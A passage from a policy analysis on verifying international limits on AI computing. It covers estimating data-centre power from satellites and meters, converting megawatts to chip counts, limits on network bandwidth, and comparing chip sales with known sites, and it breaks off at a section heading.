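The evidence for Stargate Abilene is unusually good. Its substations, gas turbines and rows of chillers are all visible from above, and Crusoe, the site's developer, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report. Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power capacity, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

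The highest estimate is 37 percent above the lowest. Epoch AI considers this a relatively narrow range, and it is precise for public research on a private site. But for a campus with eight such buildings, the same range would run from about 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. Adding buildings wouldn't reduce the percentage uncertainty much, because they share a design and a mistake about one would probably apply to all.

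The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, which involved judging which sources to believe. Under a treaty, the owner's government would have a reason to argue for the lowest estimate and its rival for the highest. The rival might also have fewer estimates, because a secretive government wouldn't let a company publish its power capacity or its number of chips.

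### Installed capacity and actual draw

All these methods estimate installed capacity, which is the most power a site could use. Its actual draw at any moment depends on the weather and how busy the chips are.

Ordinary satellite images can show that a site is running. At CoreWeave's campus in Virginia, the sign was coloured smears from turning fans, which appear because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites smears on many fans and cars parked at the entrances as strong evidence that two Meta buildings were operating. It estimates the buildings' IT power capacity at 133 megawatts, but the smears would probably look much the same if the chips were half idle.

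If there is no direct sign of activity, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready by then. Some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, while others wait until a group of chips is online.

Thermal images could give more detail. SatVu says its infrared picture of the Rockdale bitcoin mine shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active and which are dormant. It also says such images can show how activity is spread across a site and whether new sections are starting up on schedule. SatVu sells these images, and its announcement includes no measurements of the mine's power use. Its claim to distinguish active from dormant equipment is plausible, but the announcement isn't evidence that anyone can calculate a site's power use from its heat.

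Thermal images can reveal whether particular machines are running. In *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*, Simon published thermal footage he filmed of the Southaven turbines in late January 2026. It showed xAI running turbines without a permit, nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency had reiterated that they needed one. But Simon used a drone, which can get much closer than the satellites a rival state would have to rely on.

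Utility records measure a site's power draw more directly, but they leave out electricity from its own turbines. A data centre that bought 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year drew an average of 100 megawatts from the grid, because a year has 8,760 hours. It might have 100 megawatts of equipment that ran constantly or 200 megawatts that ran at half load.

A ceiling meant to limit the number of chips should use a site's installed capacity rather than its power draw. Idle chips still count, and a site that draws 90 megawatts one week and 40 the next may have the same chips in both. Limiting draw would also require constant measurement, whereas capacity changes only when workers install or remove equipment, which is often visible in satellite images. SALT I similarly counted silos whether or not they held missiles.

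For each site, observers could use the lower of the cooling and electrical estimates, because the chips can't run beyond either limit for long. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, this would have been the cooling estimate, about 850 megawatts of IT power. The method would overcount sites with spare equipment in both systems. An overcount is probably easier to deal with than an undercount, because an owner whose site looks too large has a reason to show the other side why the estimate is wrong.

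### What a power meter can show

If two states agreed to allow some equipment at each other's sites, they could attach a power meter to the cable that supplies a data centre. The site's capacity would be at least the highest reading. If the cooling equipment suggests that a site could draw at most 150 megawatts in total, and the meter once recorded 120, the site's capacity is between 120 and 150 megawatts, allowing for errors in the cooling estimate. Inspectors could read the meter without entering the server hall or learning what models the company was building.

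A faster meter might also show whether a site is training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use has no single rhythm when chips answer users' requests, because the servers keep changing which requests they process together.

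Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to find the rhythm of AI training in a data centre's power use. The rhythm varies because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one, so a hot or faulty chip can slow the whole run. Their method tracks these changes with a technique used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. In simulations of ordinary operation, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, so utility meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour are far too slow.

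The method examines data in five-minute periods, 288 a day. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a site that never trained a model would still set off about three alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for repeated detections.

In the simulations, one training run also used 90 percent of the site's peak AI power. A smaller run would be harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre, where batteries and power supplies might smooth out the rhythm. Other work with a similar cycle would also trigger an alarm, because the method detects only the rhythm. This wouldn't affect a limit on installed capacity, because the meter would only have to record how much power the site uses.

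## From megawatts to chips

A site's IT power limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing that power by what each chip and its supporting equipment need:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power one AI chip is designed to draw, which manufacturers usually publish. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, to account for the server's ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The IT overhead of 1.14 adds 14 percent for the site's other computing equipment. This is Epoch AI's standard figure, which it bases on expert advice and one of Nvidia's reference designs.

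Using the formula requires knowing or guessing the type of chip. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was buying at the time and allows three months between sale and installation. It assumes, for instance, that a Google data centre running in early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of TPU. This method works tolerably well for American companies, whose purchases analysts follow closely, but it would work less well for a country that buys some of its chips from smugglers.

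### Three generations in 100 megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power*. With the rest of its server, the figure is about 1,300 watts, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The server overhead is therefore 1,300 ÷ 700, or about 1.86. For a site with 100 megawatts of IT power:

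700 watts × 1.86 × 1.14 = about 1,480 watts per chip

100 megawatts ÷ 1,480 watts = about 67,500 H100s

The next-generation chip, the B200 in Nvidia's GB200 racks, draws up to 1,200 watts. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* gives 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, or 1,833 watts per chip, so the server overhead is a factor of about 1.53. Multiplying that by the IT overhead gives 1.74, the combined factor that Epoch AI also uses for many other servers. Each chip then needs 2,088 watts, and the site can hold about 47,900 of them.

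SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists the chip at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 2.5 times the H100's speed. The 47,900 chips therefore equal about 121,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also gives a lower power figure of 1.87 kilowatts per chip, even though it includes a share of the cooling. At that figure, the same power would run about 53,500 chips, 12 percent more.

The newest generation is Rubin. Nvidia doesn't list the power of a single Rubin in its specifications, but it does say there that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of them. That 100 megawatts is total capacity, and Nvidia assumes a PUE of 1.1 in its planning example, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 44,000.

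That number depends on a power-management system called MaxLPS, which Nvidia says lets the same site hold up to 40 percent more chips. Without it, the site would hold about 31,400.

| Chips in 100 megawatts of IT power | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.48 kW | 67,500 | 67,500 | 67,500 |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 2.09 kW | 47,900 | 121,000 | 121,000 |
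| Rubin without MaxLPS | 3.18 kW | 31,400 | 278,000 | 127,000 |
| Rubin with MaxLPS | 2.27 kW | 44,000 | 389,000 | 178,000 |

The number of chips and the amount of computing move in opposite directions. If a state replaced its H100s with Rubins running without MaxLPS, it could truthfully say it had cut its chip stock by more than half. But its computing capacity would have risen fourfold by the 8-bit measure and not quite doubled by the 16-bit measure. Nearly all of the 16-bit gain would have come with the B200.

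### Adding chips with software

Operators traditionally reserve enough power for every rack to run at full power at once. The racks rarely do, and Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. MaxLPS monitors each rack and moves unused power to others that need it. Nvidia describes a group of racks that leaves 170 of its 540 reserved kilowatts unused. Sharing that power makes room for another rack without reserving more.

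In Nvidia's tests, sharing power cut the amount an operator must reserve for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts, which allows 39 percent more racks on the same supply. The amount reserved for a Rubin rack fell from 136 to 101 kilowatts. The tests used inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and training leaves less power to share. The H100-equivalents in the table assume that every chip runs at peak speed, but a site that relies on sharing power may not be able to run all its chips at that speed at once.

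The Rubin test results are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own planning figure. A rack drawing 101 kilowatts uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 1.6 with the IT overhead, compared with 2.27 in the table. Perhaps the test workload was unusually light. If an operator could run a whole site that way, 100 megawatts would support about 62,500 Rubins, twice the 31,400 without MaxLPS. So even an observer who knew both the site's power and the type of chip could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two.

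Nvidia advises operators to provide enough space, cooling and network capacity for the full number of racks from the start, even if they fill only some of the positions at first. They can then add racks over several years without refitting the building. An observer who measured the site's cooling and electrical supply would see no change as the number of racks grew.

### Five buildings at Omaha

Google's Omaha data centre shows how much the chip generation can matter at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers three finished buildings and projects two more, each with the same IT power.

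| Building | In operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The site now has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by July 2028. Power would grow by two-thirds and computing capacity to about 4.5 times its current level, so capacity per megawatt would be about 2.7 times as high. The last building would hold ten times as much computing capacity as the first.

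Nobody outside Google has counted these chips. Epoch AI infers them from what Google was buying or is likely to buy, so the rise in computing per megawatt is an assumption about chips that can't be confirmed from the images. As of May 2026, construction of buildings 4 and 5 had not begun, and the evidence for them is cleared land.

The 79-megawatt figure is also uncertain. It is less than half of the 175 to 211 megawatts estimated from the cooling towers on one Omaha building, and Epoch AI's timeline doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling. If the true power were higher, each building would hold proportionally more chips, but computing per megawatt would rise by the same factor.

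The trend itself is plausible. A tenfold increase between April 2024 and July 2028 is about 1.7-fold a year, close to the rate of about 1.6-fold a year that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites for chips in general. At 1.6-fold a year, computing per megawatt would double in about 18 months and grow more than tenfold in five years, the intended life of the SALT I Interim Agreement.

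Epoch AI's projection also assumes that the older buildings keep their original chips. If Google refitted all five buildings with the chips expected in the last one, the site would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than double the projection, with the same 395 megawatts.

Sites running today also differ in how much computing they get from each megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has the most IT power of any site that Epoch AI tracks, at 1,037 megawatts, but ranks third in computing, with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 9 percent less power and 36 percent more computing. Stargate Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The Chinese site in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* has 123,000 H100-equivalents at 221 megawatts, or about 560 per megawatt.

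If those last two sites are typical of their countries, an equal ceiling in megawatts would allow the United States more than twice as much computing as China. American export controls probably explain some of the gap. China would have good reason to reject such a ceiling, or to demand better chips in return for accepting it.

### How far the comparison with MIRVs holds

Refitting a server hall is like putting a MIRVed missile in an old silo, because the visible structure stays the same while its contents become several times more capable. The tenfold difference between the first and last buildings at Omaha is about as large as the difference Poseidon made to a submarine tube. Chips are a worse problem in one respect, because a missile can lift only so many warheads, while each new generation of chips has done more computing per watt than the last.

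But new chips are hard to acquire in secret. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. Refitting one 79-megawatt building at Omaha would therefore cost roughly $2 billion. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to pay for their MIRVs, but they made them in their own closed weapons plants. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, so most buyers depend on a foreign supplier that keeps records. Without new chips, a state can't use the room for more computing power that a megawatt ceiling leaves it.

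New racks may also need new cooling equipment. Nvidia says Rubin racks use only liquid cooling, so a hall built for air-cooled servers would need new pipes inside and perhaps different equipment outside. A satellite could photograph the outdoor equipment. Epoch AI noticed when xAI switched the original Colossus from chillers to cooling towers.

This is an unreliable warning, though. If the hall's power stays the same, so does its heat, and the old outdoor equipment may handle it. Rubin racks accept water as warm as 45°C, which outdoor air can cool in many climates with little help from chillers. Replacing one liquid-cooled generation with the next might need no outdoor work. If analysts did see new cooling units, they wouldn't know whether the owner had installed newer chips or was repairing old equipment.

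### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing infrastructure behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or the power consumption from an image.

The Federation of American Scientists called this view conservative. It replied that images can independently confirm visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. It agreed that images can't show the chips themselves, and concluded that they are useful for checking construction rather than measuring computing.

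Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Epoch AI's estimates were accurate enough to show that Colossus 2 was far short of a gigawatt.

The objection is correct about the type of chip. In the table of chip generations, the most computing that 100 megawatts can power is almost six times the least. A building's age narrows this range somewhat, because a hall that opened in 2024 can't have opened with Rubin chips, but after a few years it could hold almost any type of chip. The number of chips is also uncertain, because it depends on the type as well as the power. The reply from the Federation of American Scientists doesn't really answer this part of the objection, since a broad estimate of electrical capacity can be correct while the estimate of computing is several times too low.

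### Adding up a country

In a national total, independent errors in the power estimates partly cancel. The factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives for its estimates corresponds to a standard error of about 26 percent for one site. If a country has 50 sites with 100 megawatts each, the error on the total is:

26 percent ÷ √50 = 3.7 percent

On a total of 5,000 megawatts, that is about 184 megawatts, which is less precise than the American count of finished Soviet silos but still reasonably precise.

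An error that affects every site in the same direction doesn't shrink like this. The total error is then:

total error = √(shared error² + independent error² ÷ number of sites)

The B200 shows how easily a shared error can arise. TweakTown reports that the chip draws around 1,000 watts in some of Nvidia's servers and 1,200 in others. With the same overheads, choosing the wrong version would change the estimated number of chips by up to 20 percent at every site. Combining a 20 percent shared error with the 3.7 percent error from power gives a total error of 20.3 percent. With 500 sites instead of 50, the total would still be 20 percent.

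Mistaking the chip generation would cause a much larger error. If analysts assumed that all 50 sites held B200s when they actually held Rubins with MaxLPS, they would estimate about 6 million H100-equivalents instead of about 19.5 million. Neither better photographs of the cooling equipment nor a power meter at every site would correct this.

### The size of violation a count could reveal

A government would want to be fairly sure before accusing a rival of cheating, so it might wait until its estimate is about two standard errors above the ceiling. If the ceiling is 5,000 megawatts and the only errors are independent ones, it would make the accusation when its estimate is about 7 percent, or 360 megawatts, over the ceiling, which is equivalent to between three and four extra sites.

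A state that exceeded the ceiling by 360 megawatts would have an even chance of escaping notice, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance of detection would reach 95 percent if the state exceeded the ceiling by about 13 percent, or 660 megawatts. That much power could run enough B200s to equal about 800,000 H100s. Analysts might well notice the construction of six or seven new sites before the total looked suspicious.

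If the ceiling is in H100-equivalents, the 20 percent shared error is the main source of uncertainty. For a country allowed 6 million, the alarm level would be about 40 percent, or 2.4 million, above the ceiling. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the world's largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A state could therefore, without concealing any buildings, hide enough computing within the margin of error for a run of nearly that size.

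If chips smuggled into China provide about a third of the country's computing power, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, China has about 50 percent more computing power than its legal chips alone would provide. A count based on electrical power, with an alarm level of 40 percent, would only just detect that increase.

These figures apply to sites that observers know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find sites down to about 10 megawatts. A site of that size filled with Rubin chips could hold between 28,000 and 39,000 H100-equivalents.

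Counting megawatts can't reveal whether a country has replaced its chips with newer ones. If the country with 50 sites replaced all its H100s with Rubins, its computing would rise from about 3.4 million H100-equivalents to at least 13.9 million, but a perfect measurement of its IT power would still give 5,000 megawatts.

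## Network fabric and dispersed sites

A site's power limits how many chips it can run, but how many of them can train one model together depends on the network fabric. If the links are slow, 10,000 chips in one hall are little more useful for a large training run than separate racks. A limit on the network might therefore restrain training even if the number of chips stayed uncertain.

### Why slow links leave chips idle

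The simplest way to split a training run across groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. In each step, every group computes its own proposed corrections to the model's parameters, known as gradients. The groups exchange these, average them and apply the same correction before starting the next step.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart calculate how much data groups of chips would have to exchange to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. Each training step took 6.2 seconds, so to exchange gradients within that time, each group of 128 chips would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. If the exchange took 60 seconds and the chips had to wait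 for it, training would take roughly ten times as long.

Chips within a group also split up individual calculations, so they exchange results many times in a single step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta keeps the most demanding traffic within one zone of a building and sends only the data-parallel traffic between buildings.

### Links within a rack, a hall and a country

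Links between chips carry less data per second as distance grows. Nvidia lists a two-way total of 3,000 gigabytes a second for each Rubin chip's connection to the rest of its rack, and 450 for its connection to other racks. Between buildings, Meta provides only a third to an eighth of the capacity that all the chips would need to send data at full speed.

Links between distant campuses are slower still. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who put the capacity of the company's long-distance AI network at up to 400 terabits a second. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site uses B200 chips with the computing power of 769,000 H100s, which would mean about 300,000 B200s. If all 400 terabits a second went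 to Atlanta, each chip's share would be about 1.3 gigabits a second. Inside the hall, according to Converge Digest, each chip has an 800-gigabit-a-second connection, about 600 times as much.

| Link | Capacity per chip | What an outside observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 3,000 gigabytes a second (Rubin) | Nothing |
| Between racks in a hall | 450 gigabytes a second (Rubin) | Nothing |
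| Between buildings | A third to an eighth of full speed (Meta) | Perhaps trenches during construction |
| Between distant campuses | Well under 1 gigabyte a second (Microsoft) | Cable works, permits and company announcements |

### Fibre works, equipment sales and inspections

Long-distance fibre is the easiest part of the network to notice. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that builders would bury new cables along major highways, and expects complicated permitting for work across state borders. Outside analysts can sometimes trace these projects. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* named four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, 15 to 50 miles apart, and predicted that high-bandwidth fibre would join them into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

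Even after finding the cable, an observer would know little about its capacity. In Epoch AI's example, one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second, or about 51 terabits, and a cable with 120 pairs carries about 6,100, but the trench looks the same for both. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, compared with $6,700 for all 120 pairs and their casing, so an owner has good reason to put in spare fibres and connect them later. A state could also use fibres in existing telephone and internet cables without digging.

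Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could watch customs records and large payments for signs of undeclared AI hardware. This would probably work better for chips than for network equipment. In Epoch AI's example, each site needs about 240 switches for its long-distance links. At $20,000 each, that is a $4.8 million order for a site that costs billions. Microsoft's Atlanta network uses commodity switches, so a similar order might come from an ordinary cloud company. A state that makes its own equipment would leave no customs record, and shell companies can disguise the payments.

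Inspectors inside the hall could see which racks are cabled together and how fast the switches are. Wasil and colleagues list a networking limit as one rule an agreement might set for data centres, and inspections as one way to check it.

### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

A state that wanted to hide a large training run could divide the chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts above which satellites can reliably find a data centre. The state might not need new buildings, since hundreds of existing data centres have enough power for 5,000 H100s.

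The example is from November 2024, and newer chips make it more worrying. Twenty 6-megawatt sites filled with Rubin chips could hold the equivalent of 330,000 to 470,000 H100s, measured by 8-bit performance.

The sites need to work together only if the forbidden run is large. A single hidden site with 5,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed would take 56 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans a training run. The same site would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in the two most permissive proposals, while all 20 sites together would need about four months.

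Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that a state could link the sites at an acceptable cost. They gave the hypothetical example of a dispersed training run that cost 30 percent more than a centralised one, and thought a government could easily afford the difference.

### What companies have trained across sites

Training across buildings is now routine for the largest companies. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Li and colleagues report that 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings and that the chips stayed busy. Meta plans to link regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, because no single place can supply enough power.

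How much speed a run loses depends on the type of model and how engineers divide the work. Li and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, on 128 H100s with the links between clusters cut to a sixteenth of full capacity. Placing different layers of the model in different clusters was 49 percent faster than data parallelism. For a conventional model on 64 H100s, data parallelism was the faster method by 28 percent. These are small tests, but they suggest that a poor choice of method can slow a run more than the distance does.

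There is less evidence for sites hundreds of kilometres apart. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting a single training job. This is weaker evidence than a measured run because Microsoft is describing what it built the network to do.

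The clearest measurement comes from Google. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Each group trains its own copy of the model and doesn't wait for the others. The model is divided into 24 pieces, and the groups synchronise one piece at each step, so each piece is synchronised only once every 24 steps. The run was about as fast as one in a single data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived because they had not reserved extra bandwidth.

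The resulting models seem about as good as those from ordinary training. In a separate comparison using 9-billion-parameter models, those trained with the new method scored 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for those trained the ordinary way.

Douillard and colleagues also calculated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need across eight sites, with steps of five seconds, to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time. Ordinary training needs 37 gigabits a second. Their method needs 0.15 if it sends 4 bits for each value instead of 16. If bandwidth needs grow in proportion to model size, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 3,000 gigabits a second with ordinary training, which is about 6 percent of what one pair of fibres can carry. With their method it would need about 12, close to the 10-gigabit internet connection that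 Epoch AI gives as an example of a business line. This is a long extrapolation from a simulation of a much smaller model, but it suggests that a hidden run might not need new cables.

With dedicated fibre, ordinary data parallelism can work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI planned a hypothetical run on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradients come to about 1,150 terabits. Sending them at 6,000 terabits a second takes about 0.19 seconds, and the signal's travel time adds 0.024 seconds. Each step lasts about 5 seconds, so the run would be at most 5 percent slower than on a single site. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

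Scher and Thiergart's expectation has held up well, and 30 percent now looks like a high estimate of the penalty for sites with good links. Companies still have reasons to prefer one large site, which is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. In November 2025 Epoch AI guessed that single large sites would remain the norm for another two years. But a state trying to evade a ceiling would care more about staying hidden than about convenience.

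### Network fabric as a proxy

The network is a poor match for most of the criteria drawn from the missile silo. A large training run needs many chips joined by fast links, but many other uses need far fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that around ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, and that perhaps 128 are enough to generate text efficiently. A state could therefore leave most of its chips in small, unconnected groups and still get a lot of use from them.

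Most of the network is also hidden under the roof, and workers can replace switches and cables there between satellite passes. Only the long-distance cables take long enough to build that observers have a good chance of noticing the work.

A given amount of network equipment also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA launches Vera Rubin architecture at CES 2026* shows that the bandwidth between racks doubled from 800 to 1,600 gigabits a second per chip in one generation. Training methods change the ratio even more, since the Google method needs about 1/250 of the bandwidth of ordinary training. If a treaty limited long-distance capacity based on what ordinary training needs, a state could switch methods and train across many more sites without exceeding the limit.

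States can't count network fabric from outside a data centre. New fibre between several small sites would be a good reason to look at them more closely, but it wouldn't show how many chips they held or whether they were training a model together. To check the network itself, states would need access to the data halls.

### Limiting the bandwidth that leaves a group

Scher and Thiergart propose a rule that inspectors could check on site. Chips would sit in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group but a connection of only 1 megabit a second to anything outside it. The chips could still generate text, but training a large model across groups would be very slow.

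The rule works because text is tiny compared with gradients. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them (2¹⁷ = 131,072). Meta's figures suggest that 128 chips could read about 40,000 tokens a second:

40,000 tokens × 17 bits = 680,000 bits a second, or 85 kilobytes

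The limit of 1 megabit a second, or 125 kilobytes, is somewhat more than sending the text takes. Exchanging gradients in the ordinary way takes 131 gigabytes a second, about 1.5 million times as much as the text.

Better training methods reduce this gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for groups that exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Training would then need about 13 megabytes a second, which is still 100 times the limit. The compression reported in 2026 is well within that allowance. Douillard and colleagues found that 4 bits per value worked almost as well as 16, but that 2 bits made the model much worse. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that a very small model needed about 5 bits.

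The limit would be inconvenient for ordinary users. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse the switch to exchange gradients, but at 6.2 seconds a step, the groups would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. The longest interval in the tests that Scher and Thiergart cite is 500 steps. Groups that generate images or video might need more than 1 megabit per second, and would then have to accept closer supervision.

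A more serious weakness is that training increasingly includes generating text, such as practice answers or new training data, which developers then use to improve the model. Most of that generation could go on within the limit. The group size would also have to shrink as chips improve, because 128 Rubins at full 16-bit speed could reach 10²⁴ operations in 23 days without any outside connection.

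Only people or equipment inside the hall could verify the limit. Scher and Thiergart propose random inspections, security cameras and checks on the supply of approved cables. They would also enclose each group of chips in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for joint training. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the code, the model or the data. But a state that left the agreement could quickly reconnect its chips with faster cables.

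For 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 780 separate groups. With enough access to do that, they could count the chips directly and would not need a proxy.

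## Chips without halls and halls without chips

Observers who can't enter a data centre can still compare the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number that known buildings probably hold. The difference is currently very large. It would be suspicious if every chip went straight into a known hall, but most of it probably has an innocent explanation.

### Chips sold and chips placed

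Epoch AI makes this comparison for the whole world. It divides the estimated capacity of the sites in its database by all deployed AI computing, which it calculates from chip sales. Its coverage figure for December 2026 is 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

Earlier attempts located far fewer chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 systems from public information but covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. In November 2025 Epoch AI started again with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, or roughly 15 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026 (the database now has 99), so a few dozen very large sites evidently account for more capacity than hundreds of small ones.

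The rise from 15 to 46 percent slightly overstates the improvement, because the first figure is a share of chips delivered and the second is a share of chips deployed. Perhaps 12 to 14 million H100-equivalents were running in November 2025, so the first figure would be nearer 20 percent as a share of chips deployed.

The five largest sites in the database have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If all 99 sites matched that, their 15.7 gigawatts would support about 17 million H100-equivalents. By this rough calculation, if the database covered 46 percent of the total, another 20 million would be running elsewhere. That remainder would be fewer than 5 million at 79 percent coverage and about 40 million at 30 percent. No one could notice a secret stock of a million in a remainder this uncertain.

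A chip missing from the database isn't necessarily hidden. It may be in one of the smaller or older halls that Epoch AI mostly leaves out, or at a site its researchers haven't covered yet. The sales figures also include chips that have since been retired, though Epoch AI thinks this has little effect because most of the stock is new.

### Chips traced to an owner

A chip's buyer is easier to identify than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data, which links 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other owners.

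Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China probably bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. If the Chinese total of 1.12 million counted individual chips, the H20s alone would exceed it. In H100-equivalents, they come to only about 224,000, well within the total.

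Most of the "everyone else" group can also be explained. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that smaller cloud companies are probably the largest part of it. There are dozens of these, and the biggest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity. The group also includes projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. It probably includes chips smuggled into China too, because the Chinese total covers only official purchases.

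Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound rests on their judgement of how much could be traced, and nobody has yet done the tracing.

The bound is also no larger than some of the errors in the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisation found it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the "other" group by around a million H100-equivalents. Another discrepancy is still unexplained. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, whereas Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the difference of 460,000 chips comes to 1.15 million. Epoch AI suspects that its price assumptions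 or its split between chip generations are the cause, and neither would involve concealment.

The count also needs updating, because it describes the end of 2025, when five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That concentration helps with tracing, but the stock has grown quickly since. At the 2.6-fold annual growth reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 52 million by the end of 2026. If 5 percent were still untraceable, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, the bound would now be about 2.6 million. For comparison, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

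Even a perfect list of owners wouldn't give a total for each country. Epoch AI doesn't record where the chips are, and American companies often build abroad. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. Epoch AI leaves this renting out of its smuggling estimate because the chips never enter China.

### Chips waiting for a hall

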